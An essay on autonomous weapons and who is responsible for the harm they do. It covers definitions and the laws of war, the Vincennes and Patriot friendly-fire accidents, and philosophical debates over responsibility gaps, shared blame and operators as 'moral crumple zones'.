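# Morally responsible engineering of autonomous weapons: design, realistic testing and the training of commanders

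## Autonomous weapons and the people who answer for them

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval once a person has activated it. Simple ones are old. They include naval mines that explode when a hull touches them, for which states agreed rules in 1907, and the automatic guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer autonomous weapons can fly, search wide areas and use software to recognise targets. More than a decade of talks in Geneva has produced no treaty on them, and the states there agreed in 2026, as A News reported, to spend another two years on the subject.

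Much of the argument over autonomous weapons concerns who is responsible for the harm they do. If a soldier shoots a civilian, a court can ask what the soldier knew and intended, but the person who launches an autonomous weapon may never see the civilian it kills, and the engineers who wrote its software may have finished their work years before. Some writers hold that careful engineering can keep people answerable if armed forces decide early who answers for what, build limits into the weapon, test it in realistic combat conditions and train the commanders who use it. Others think no amount of such work will be enough.

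### What makes a weapon autonomous

The US Department of Defense's policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human", but also that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

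The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same words and also explains the mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or sound. The weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The ICRC (2026) later stressed that the user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where.

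Both definitions depend on what the weapon does, and neither requires artificial intelligence. Some kinds of autonomy don't count under either, such as a missile steering itself or locking on to a target a person has already picked. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon exempts them from its directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means. The American wording may change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report.

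### A munition that searches for armoured vehicles

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. In a hypothetical example, a commander marks twelve square kilometres of farmland on a map and sets a search time of forty minutes. The munition flies there and scans the ground with a camera and a heat sensor. If its software classes a vehicle as armoured, the munition dives on that vehicle and explodes. If the forty minutes pass without a match, it disarms itself and comes down. An operator at the launch site watches the video and can call off the search or a dive while the radio link holds.

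The Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a type of target, even one model of tank, is not. The munition therefore counts as autonomous, because "armoured vehicles in this area" describes a type.

If a scout had reported four tanks on a particular track and the operator had sent the munition after those four, the same aircraft with the same software could count as semi-autonomous. The directive also puts some homing missiles that lock on after launch in that category, provided their crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen targets. The label therefore depends partly on how people use a weapon, so inspecting the hardware isn't always enough to classify it.

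### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often sort weapons by the human's role in the "loop" that runs from finding a target to striking it. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody can intervene after the weapon is activated.

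A remotely piloted drone normally belongs in the first category because a person picks the target and fires, even though the pilot may be on another continent and the aircraft may hold its own course and height. Decision-support systems also belong there, since this software proposes or ranks targets but a person decides whether to attack. The ICRC leaves such software out of its definition. The boundary is less clear in practice, because a person who approves suggestions too fast to check them is only nominally in the loop.

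Under the directive, a weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous and is termed "operator-supervised". According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use are supervised this way, and most of them operate only where civilians are absent. The loitering munition begins its flight with a human on the loop. If the enemy jams the radio link, the human is out of the loop, although the weapon itself has not changed.

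American doctrine may be moving in the same direction. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting guidance but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters who read the document found a chapter that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (reprinted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). That would move humans from "in the loop" to "on the loop". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the official described present practice and the chapter concerned the future.

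Many critics of these weapons ask for "meaningful human control", which means that people understand a weapon well enough, and have enough influence over it, to answer for what it does. The directive sets a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could meet it by exercising judgment before launch, even with no control over the weapon afterwards.

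### Three rules of war

Autonomous weapons, like rifles, fall under international humanitarian law, which governs how people fight. Its three main rules on attacks are distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle can be a lawful target during that use and becomes civilian again afterwards, but it looks the same to a sensor throughout. Tanks and armoured personnel carriers are military objectives "by nature", so their status seldom changes between launch and strike. The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to such targets, and the invented munition looks for armour for the same reason. People are harder to distinguish, because a soldier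 who is putting down a rifle to surrender and one who is about to shoulder it may produce similar sensor readings. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people at all.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying a tank may offer the same advantage whether it is alone in a field or beside a crowded market, but proportionality is easy to judge only in the field. The munition's software would class the tank as armoured in both places, and that classification doesn't reflect the risk to civilians.

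Under the rule of precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to check the target, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Suppose refugees' cars turn onto a road through the marked area ten minutes after launch. If the operator can see them and the danger of an unlawful strike is plain, the operator must call the munition off. The ICRC adds that the rule may oblige a commander to use another weapon if one is available that would let a person intervene and so reduce the harm.

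All of these judgments belong to people. The ICRC objects to talk of a weapon making a "decision", since a human always decides to launch the attack. In its view, the attack begins when the weapon is activated, so the commander has to judge at that moment every strike the weapon might make anywhere in the marked area during the forty minutes. The ICRC acknowledges that states and lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. If it is right, the size of the area and the length of the search are legal matters as much as tactical ones, because nobody can foresee every possible strike over a whole province for a week.

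### What it takes to be responsible

Philosophers usually blame a person for a harm only if conditions of knowledge, control and freedom are met. The person must have known what the action was likely to do, or at least had good reason to find out. The outcome must have depended on what the person did, and the person must have been able to do otherwise. Some philosophers drop the last condition because they think people who do exactly what they wanted to do are to blame even if they had no alternative.

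A commander who has read that the munition's software confuses combine harvesters with armoured carriers, and who freely launches it over farmland at harvest time, meets all the conditions for responsibility. If the test report omitted this error, the commander lacks the knowledge and has an excuse, unless there was reason to ask. If jamming cuts the link, the operator loses control of the strike, though the commander had control of the launch. An operator who has two seconds to stop a dive has very little freedom to act. Responsibility also comes in degrees, and several people can each bear much of it for the same death.

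Command responsibility is a narrower, legal idea. It makes a commander criminally liable for crimes by subordinates if the commander knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. The commander need not have ordered or wanted the crimes. The doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a munition cannot commit one because it has no intentions. *The Culture of Command* (Pyle, 2019) quotes the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who argues that command responsibility governs relations between humans and that a machine has no place in the chain of authority and obedience. Commanders remain liable for their own actions. One who knowingly sends the munition over a road full of civilian traffic can be guilty of an unlawful attack, as with artillery.

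Pyle, a US Navy lawyer, compares this doctrine with a much older naval custom that she calls the "responsibility of command", under which a captain answers for everything that happens on the ship. Her test case is the destroyer USS Fitzgerald, which collided with a merchant ship near Japan in June 2017, killing seven sailors. The captain had gone to bed, and the officer in charge of the bridge neither moved the ship out of the way nor called him, as Navy procedure required. The Navy still relieved the captain and brought him before a court-martial, then dropped the charges for reasons unrelated to their substance.

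Pyle would still hold the captain responsible if an automated steering system had made the mistake. She considers the objection that captains shape their officers through training and trust but may have almost no such influence over a machine. She replies that a machine responds consistently as its programmers intended, whereas officers have moods and sometimes break rules, so a captain who answers for officers can surely answer for a more predictable machine.

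That answer depends on how well the machine's behaviour can be predicted. A program may always give the same output for the same input, but inputs rarely repeat on a battlefield, and the ICRC doubts that commanders can foresee the effects of weapons that use machine learning. Pyle's argument works best when someone has established by testing how the machine behaves and has explained this to the captain. The custom also differs from moral blame, because a navy can end a captain's career without showing that the captain knew of the danger or could have prevented it. Pyle accepts that justice has to limit the practice.

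### Who decides what, and when

By the time the munition takes off, many people have already had a say in what it will hit.

| Who | When | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement writers | Before design starts | Which vehicles the munition must find, in what terrain and weather, and how long it must search |
| Engineers | During development | Which sensors and training images to use, how sure the software must be before a strike, and how an operator can stop it |
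| Testers | During development, before fielding and after changes | Which conditions to try, which errors to count, and whether the results support the intended use |
| Legal reviewers | Early in development and again before fielding | Whether forces could lawfully use the munition in the circumstances they expect |
| Approving officials | Before development and again before fielding | Whether to build it, whether to issue it to units, and for what uses |
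| Commanders | Days or hours before launch | Whether this weapon suits this mission, and where and for how long it may search |
| Operators | At launch and during flight | Whether the settings match the order, and whether to call the munition off |

The Department of Defense gives most of these jobs to different offices. The armed services design the weapon, arrange its legal review and certify that its operators have had the right training. Separate officials oversee the tests during development and the operational tests, in which intended users try the complete system in combat-like conditions. Commanders in the field must use the weapon only at the times and places, against the targets and under the conditions for which it was designed, tested and approved. Engineers call these limits the operating envelope.

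Suppose that the munition, thirty-one minutes into its search, dives on a combine harvester and kills the driver. The requirement writers had asked for a weapon that could find tanks under camouflage nets. To meet that requirement, the engineers lowered the score at which the software classes a shape as armoured, so it also accepted more shapes that only resemble armour. The testers tried the munition against tanks and lorries on a military range that had no farm machinery. The legal reviewer and the officials who approved the munition for open country relied on those results. Months later, a commander with a fresh report of enemy armour marked out some farmland for it to search. The operator had four seconds of grainy video by which to judge the target.

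Together, the people on this list produced a rule to strike anything within a given area and time that scores above a given threshold. The engineers fixed the threshold long before the commander set the area and the time. The harvester met all three conditions, though nobody on the list chose it as a target.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human decisions at earlier stages do not add up to human control, because they cannot substitute for control by the person who uses the weapon. The law also places the duty to judge an attack on those who plan it, decide on it and carry it out. But the commander can judge only with the information that people at earlier stages have passed on. In the harvester case, the engineers knew about the threshold but had no say over the farmland, and the commander who chose the farmland had never heard of the threshold. If that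 knowledge never reaches the person with control, each of them may have a partial excuse and nobody may meet the conditions for blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Here, one line in the test report might have been enough to warn the commander that nobody had tried the software on farm machinery.

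## Two accidents with automated air-defence systems

The harvester strike is imaginary, but investigators have found that many people's errors combined in a similar way in two real accidents. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner using Aegis, a system that joins a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, batteries of the US Army's ground-based Patriot air-defence system shot down a British and an American warplane. Both systems tracked aircraft automatically by rules that engineers had written, and neither used machine learning. People gave the order to fire on the Vincennes and in the battery that hit the British aircraft, so neither system was acting as an autonomous weapon in those cases. But the crews had only minutes to judge a target that they knew from symbols and numbers.

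### An airliner reported as a fighter

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz, where the US Navy was protecting tankers during the war between Iran and Iraq. Iraq had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, by mistake the year before, and commanders had since told captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners and military aircraft shared.

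The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs what followed almost second by second. At 10:13 local time the Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, and headed towards the ship.

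The ship's radar detected the aircraft at 47 nautical miles. An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for everything that flew out of Iran. The crew then queried it with IFF ("identification friend or foe") equipment, which sends a coded signal and reads the aircraft's coded reply. The airliner replied in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. One operator also saw a Mode II code, 1100, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. He announced over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was an F-14, and a colleague added that label to the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers.

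At 10:21 the crew told the task force commander, who was in Bahrain, that they would fire at 20 miles unless the fighter turned away. He agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so his approval involved another person in the decision without adding any evidence. At about this time an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected no fighter radar. Then he heard that it was diving towards him. He turned the firing key at 10:24:05, and 38 seconds later the first missile hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

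Aegis had recorded its own data throughout, so engineers could compare the tapes with what the crew said.

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Mode III, 6760, and nothing else | Mode II, 1100, taken to mean an F-14 |
| Height at 15 miles | About 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet, according to one air controller |
| Height around the time of firing | Over 12,000 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
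| Speed around the time of firing | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Position | Inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, just over 3 miles from the centre line | Veering off its route into an attack position |

The false code probably came from the way the operator's IFF unit worked. He had to set a "range gate", the distance from which the unit would accept replies, and the gate did not follow the aircraft he had selected. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas airport and kept it selected for almost ninety seconds, but the gate stayed near the airport. Fogarty concluded that the unit could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The main Aegis computer, which matched each reply to a track, never recorded Mode II from the airliner.

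The altitude error is harder to explain. A small readout at each console showed the correct height, but the large screens could not show altitude, so the senior officers depended on spoken reports. These were right until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, when a petty officer who helped compile the air picture began wrongly calling out that it was descending. By the end he was shouting.

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an attack unconsciously distorts the data to match that expectation. Fogarty also thought it possible that the petty officer had read out the range and others had taken it for the height, or that he had confused the two figures himself. Neither explanation is well established. The medical team arrived after the hearings had closed, and investigators could not recover what Rogers and his senior officers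 had done at their consoles. Memories were also unreliable. One supervisor recalled a height of 7,800 feet at a range of six miles, which was the airliner's height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

The captain's main air-warfare adviser could have caught the mistake by glancing at a readout. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of US Central Command, noted that the adviser had one directly in front of him. The adviser testified that he had believed men he knew to be reliable. Another officer's post might have provided a second check, but he was inexperienced and had not finished qualifying for it. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, noted that the same aircraft was at 11,000 feet and judged it to be no threat. His judgment was easier because the airliner was not heading for his ship.

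Reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the final report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. He argued that the false F-14 label had not been critical either, because without it the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the standing order to presume that every aircraft from Iran was hostile may have mattered more than the misread code. The crew had not written that order, and Crist had it corrected.

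Nobody on the ship was formally blamed. Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by any American involved and held that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly near a battle. Crist had reported a censure of one person, whose name censors removed from the US Department of Defense copy, but the defence secretary told him to withdraw it. Fogarty cleared Rogers because Rogers had acted prudently on the information he was given. The naval custom that Pyle describes, under which a captain answers for everything aboard, would have supported blaming him. American officers judged an American crew without the flight recorder or wreckage, which Iran was best placed to supply.

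Fogarty found that Aegis had performed as designed, and even that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on its data alone. But he also asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way of making the range gate follow the selected aircraft. Both changes would address design faults that had led people to make mistakes. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, written after the findings leaked, instead treated the sailors' errors as separate from the system, which it said had worked.

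The crew's preparation had gaps as well. Two months earlier, in an exercise near the Philippines, they had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft among ordinary air traffic, and they told friend from attacker mainly by Mode IV, an encrypted military code. Neither airliners nor enemy fighters send that code, so relying on it gave the crew no practice in telling the two apart. Fogarty judged the crew adequately trained but recommended that some target drones in live missile exercises imitate airliners.

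The investigation did not say who might have caught each fault beforehand, but its findings suggest some candidates.

| Stage | Failure | Who could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Large screens could not show whether an aircraft was climbing or diving | Display engineers, and officers who tried the screens in drills |
| Design | The IFF range gate stayed behind when the aircraft moved | IFF engineers, and instructors who taught operators to use it |
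| Testing | Identification tools intended mainly for the open ocean went to a strait beside a busy airport | Operational testers, and commanders who chose the ship's mission |
| Training | Exercises gave too little practice with airliners that might be hostile | Fleet trainers |
| Training | An officer who had not completed his qualification held a key air-defence post | The captain, who had certified him |

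### A bomber classed as a missile

The crew of the Vincennes misreported correct data from their computer, whereas the Patriot crew accepted an incorrect classification from theirs. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which had access to the wreckage and to American witnesses.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's computers classify what the radar detects and display the results as icons on a screen. As the Tornado began its descent at about 18,000 feet, the screen showed the icon for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The missile seemed to be coming straight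 at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query and received no answer. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

The computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including a missing IFF reply. The criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles that Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

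Two identification faults removed the chance of an easy correction. The Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 set had passed a check before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The crew had no reason to use the procedures for flying home without IFF. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the aircraft's whole IFF set.

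The battery was also operating "autonomously", here meaning separated from its headquarters, not that the missile launched itself. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that with a better picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set.

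FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the ministry attributed the accident to "unique circumstances". The exact combination of faults may have been unique, but Patriot batteries also mistook other friendly aircraft for threats. One soon shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing Lieutenant Nathan White. Another tracked an American fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, though the US Army said that nobody was hurt in the bombing.

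The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined all three incidents. According to SpaceNews's account of the public summary, the panel concluded that Patriot's computer had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a greater part in choosing targets. The panel also found that combat identification had performed poorly and that the Army could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

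The problem was already known, which is more troubling for anyone who relies on testing. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel's remark that it was "not exactly a surprise". The panel was puzzled that the deficiency "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix". Finding a fault does little good unless someone has both the duty and the budget to repair it. After the war, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, wrote that evaluating a Patriot battalion requires simulators loaded with realistic types and numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

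| Stage | Failure | Who could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The criteria for a hostile missile also fitted a descending Tornado | Software engineers, and officers who prepared Patriot for Iraq |
| Design | The cockpit gave no warning of some IFF power failures | The Tornado's engineers |
| Testing | The Army knew of weak combat identification but did not fix it | Testers, and officials who approved and funded repairs |
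| Testing | Nobody had to confirm after take-off that a Tornado's IFF was answering | RAF safety staff and airspace controllers |
| Training | Crews practised on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms | Patriot instructors and battery commanders |

Another failure was that commanders deployed a battery without its communications equipment or a full set of codes. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

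### What John Hawley found among Patriot crews

Patriot batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, which made up 18 per cent of engagements, a rate the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The general commanding the Army's air and missile defence centre asked for a study of human performance to complement the official inquiry. John Hawley, a psychologist at the laboratory with long experience of Patriot, worked on the subject and returned to it for years afterwards.

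Hawley traced the accidents to choices that the Army had made well before the war. Designers had automated much of the work without thinking hard enough about what the crew would still have to do. Operators went from controlling each engagement step by step to supervising a computer that did so, and they tended to trust it without asking when it might be wrong.

Hawley considered supervision harder to do well than control, although it looks easier. A crew may watch a screen for hours while nothing happens, then have seconds to notice that one icon makes no sense. People are poor at staying alert during such long waits. Crews also get little practice at judging tracks, because the computer normally does it.

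The Army's training did not make up for this. Crews rehearsed fixed sequences of actions until they could perform them quickly, which taught them to operate the console but not to question it. Hawley recommended that designers give operators a real part in the decision and the information they need for it, and that the Army train for expertise by replacing routine drills with longer practice on ambiguous situations.

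His argument rests on a few accidents, examined after the fact. No crews with different training faced the same targets, so nobody can say how many lives better training would have saved. But other evidence supports him. The RAF board found that Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". According to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let officers' skills at tracking aircraft "atrophy". Experiments on automation bias test the claim about trust more directly.

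The old training made sense because a ballistic missile gives a crew very little time, and a crew that doubts every icon may let a real missile through. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's record against missiles a substantial success. But the habits from that training did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft. Under Hawley's remedy, crews would have to distinguish that situation from a missile barrage.

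### A second source of evidence

The two accidents seem to call for opposite remedies. Rogers might not have shot down the airliner if he had trusted Aegis over his crew, whereas the Patriot crew should have been more sceptical of its computer. A general rule, whether to trust machines more or to trust them less, would therefore have prevented only one of the accidents.

Both crews lacked a working check from a second source. A person approved each shot, but had either no independent information or no time to use it. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was available, but nobody who could stop the shot compared it with the shouted reports. In Kuwait, the crew had no wider air picture to compare the icon with.

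This lesson probably carries over to newer weapons, but the accidents do not show how often machine learning would mistake a target or how well tests would reveal its errors. Aegis did not identify aircraft types, which Crowe stressed was still a matter for human judgment. Patriot did classify its targets, using criteria that the RAF board could examine and judged too broad. A classifier that has learned from examples may have no written criteria to examine, so engineers would have to find the same weakness by testing the software on many aircraft, including friendly ones coming in to land with a silent IFF set.

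## Deciding who answers for what before the weapon is built

If a classifier has no written criteria, it is harder to say that the engineers who trained it chose its targets. The philosopher Andreas Matthias developed this idea for learning machines in general in a 2004 paper, *The Responsibility Gap*, which gave the problem its name. The author of an ordinary program writes every rule it follows, so if it does harm, someone wrote a bad rule or used the program carelessly. A machine that goes on learning in use may follow rules that its maker never saw and could not have predicted. Matthias concluded that nobody controls such a machine well enough to deserve blame for what it does, so society must either do without it or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm.

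### Programmer, commander and machine

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft, run by advanced artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have made clear that they want to surrender.

1. People may fight a war only if someone is justly answerable for the deaths in it.
2. A person is justly answerable for a death only if that person could have controlled or predicted what caused it.
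3. The programmers could not control or predict whom the weapon would attack.
4. Neither could the commander who launched it.
5. The weapon itself cannot be answerable for anything, and there is no better candidate.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. First, if they warned buyers that the weapon might sometimes attack the wrong target, whoever uses it knowing this takes on the risk. Second, if the weapon acts on what it has learned since it left the factory, blaming its programmers is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The second reason applies poorly to the munition that hunts armoured vehicles if its software stays the same after testing. Its engineers chose the training images and the score at which it strikes. They cannot foresee each strike, but they can measure how often the software mistakes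 a lorry for a tank.

Armies already hold commanders responsible for weapons that sometimes go astray, such as artillery. Sparrow accepts that they could do the same with slightly autonomous weapons. But he thinks this becomes unfair as weapons become more autonomous, because the order to launch then does less to determine who is killed. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control fully but understand too little to bear the blame.

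Few people in this debate want to blame the machine. Sparrow thinks that blame makes sense only where punishment does, and that a machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) also rejects blaming machines, on the grounds that they cannot recognise moral reasons as such.

Miller rejects the second premise, at least as Sparrow uses it. He argues that commanders and politicians are responsible for the unjust harm that follows if they decide to use a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable. So are designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information. In an earlier policy note, *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) wrote that "there is not a moral responsibility gap", even if there is a legal one, but his later article qualifies this with "arguably".

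The hedge seems right. Every driver knows that cars sometimes kill, but we do not blame a careful driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning. People who knowingly take a general risk are blameworthy only if taking it was unreasonable. Miller's reply therefore covers reckless and careless uses of the weapon, but not the case in which everyone took reasonable care and the munition still killed a farmer.

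### What failure rate to accept

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller take up that case in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) by comparing autonomous weapons with bridges. Because no engineer can build a bridge that will never fall, a regulator sets a tolerance, such as the size of flood the bridge must withstand. The engineers answer for a collapse in a smaller flood if their design was poor, and the regulator answers for it if the standard was too low. If a worse flood brings the bridge down, people may die without anyone having done wrong, and most of us accept that.

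Simpson and Müller judge a weapon's tolerance by whether it shares out risk fairly. An army may use autonomous weapons to protect its own soldiers, but not by putting civilians in greater danger. Simpson and Müller think some of these weapons could meet that standard, and that governments have a duty to regulate how companies design and make them.

This gives people on a weapons project something definite to decide before they build anything, but an error rate alone is not enough. Suppose the specification lets the munition mistake at most one in 200 large civilian vehicles for armour. If it encounters 60 of them during a search, finds no tank first and makes each error independently, the chance of it selecting one to attack is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰, or about 26 per cent. On a track with two such vehicles, the chance is about 1 per cent. The tolerance therefore has to specify the expected traffic as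 well as the error rate.

People who cross a bridge benefit from it and can usually vote for the government that regulates it, but civilians near a battlefield may do neither, so one state would be setting the risk for another state's citizens. An enemy, unlike a flood, may also try to defeat the design by disguising tanks as lorries or jamming the operator's link, so the error rate in battle could be far higher than the one measured on a test range. Even a weapon that stays within the tolerance will cause some deaths for which nobody is to blame, which Simpson and Müller can accept but anyone who holds Sparrow's first premise cannot.

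### Responsibility that people share

Miller's own answer starts from joint action, in which each person intentionally does a part, believing correctly that together they will achieve an end they all share. He gives the example of a soldier who reports a man burying a roadside bomb. A drone crew studies video of the man and judges that the report is right, the commander orders a strike and the operator fires. All of them are jointly responsible for the killing, and each is individually responsible for that outcome as well as for his or her own part in it.

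A crew that works together for an hour clearly shares an end. This is less clear for the munition's engineers, who may have left the project two years before the strike and who intended the munition to work without intending any particular attack. Miller would still include them if they had the relevant information, but in the harvester case nobody had all of it. We can fairly say that someone *should* have connected the low threshold with the farmland only if doing so was somebody's job.

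Miller argues that armed forces can close responsibility gaps by redesigning roles, and this is the most useful part of his argument for a weapons project. He separates moral responsibility from institutional responsibility, which a person has because of a post. An army can, for example, make a named officer responsible for telling commanders about every known weakness of the software. Perhaps nobody was at fault for the silence before the post existed, but an officer who holds it and says nothing is at fault morally as well as under the rules, because people are relying on that officer to speak. Miller would also consider making a whole unit criminally liable when many of its members made small contributions to a very bad outcome, with heavier punishment for commanders than for subordinates.

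In *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?* (2021), Isaac Taylor argues that a group can itself be an agent, and can be responsible for a harm even when no individual is. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who developed the theory of group agents, show how a group's decision can differ from its members' views. Suppose a board of three officials will approve a munition only if it is accurate enough, the tests matched the terrain and the operators have had enough training. The board votes on each condition separately. Each official doubts a different one, so every condition passes by two votes to one, and the board approves the weapon even though no member believes that all three conditions are met.

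Blaming the group makes sense here because the group's procedure was at fault and the group can change it. A rule that every board member must also vote on the weapon as a whole would have stopped the approval. An army or a company can also pay compensation and lose its licence or budget, but it cannot feel guilt or go to prison, and its members may find it convenient that "the organisation" is responsible. Group blame also requires a group organised enough to count as one agent. The army, the munition's manufacturer and a testing contractor may not meet that condition together, because they have separate managers and no common way of deciding.

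### The operator as a crumple zone

Sharing responsibility among many people doesn't ensure that the right ones get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the common error of blaming a human operator for an accident that the operator had little control over. She called this a "moral crumple zone" because the blame placed on the operator protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

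One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it. The panel's designers had helped cause what followed, though people could call it operator error.

The munition's operator is in a similar position. An operator who has four seconds of grainy video before a dive is easy to blame as the last person who could have stopped it. Armed forces do not always assign blame this way, and the investigation of the airliner shot down by the Vincennes cleared everyone aboard the ship. But the naval custom of holding the captain responsible, which Pyle defends, could also lead to a commander being unfairly blamed if the machine's makers never explained how it fails.

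For each duty that the safety plan gives to the operator, designers should check whether a trained person can see enough in the time available to make the judgment, and whether that person has the authority to act on it. If trials show that operators cannot tell a bus from an armoured carrier in four seconds, "the operator will check the target" should come out of the plan. The designers must then give the operator more time or assign the duty to someone who acts earlier.

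Miller makes a similar distinction among weapons that an operator can override. In the easiest case, the operator has enough time and information to judge every strike. When many aircraft attack at once, the operator may be able to stop the whole defence but not to judge each shot, and Miller holds the operator responsible only for the decision to let the defence run. The hardest case is a single fast attacker with civilians nearby, where the operator can press the stop button but has no time for an informed judgment. Using the weapon might still be justified if the attacker would otherwise kill a very large number of civilians. Miller then places the responsibility on the commanders who decided to deploy the weapon.

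### Whether handing over a killing is wrong in itself

Some critics would object to the weapon even if its makers assigned every duty perfectly. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they lack morality and mortality. On this view, a person's death should at least result from another person's decision about it, and matching sensor readings to a profile is not such a decision.

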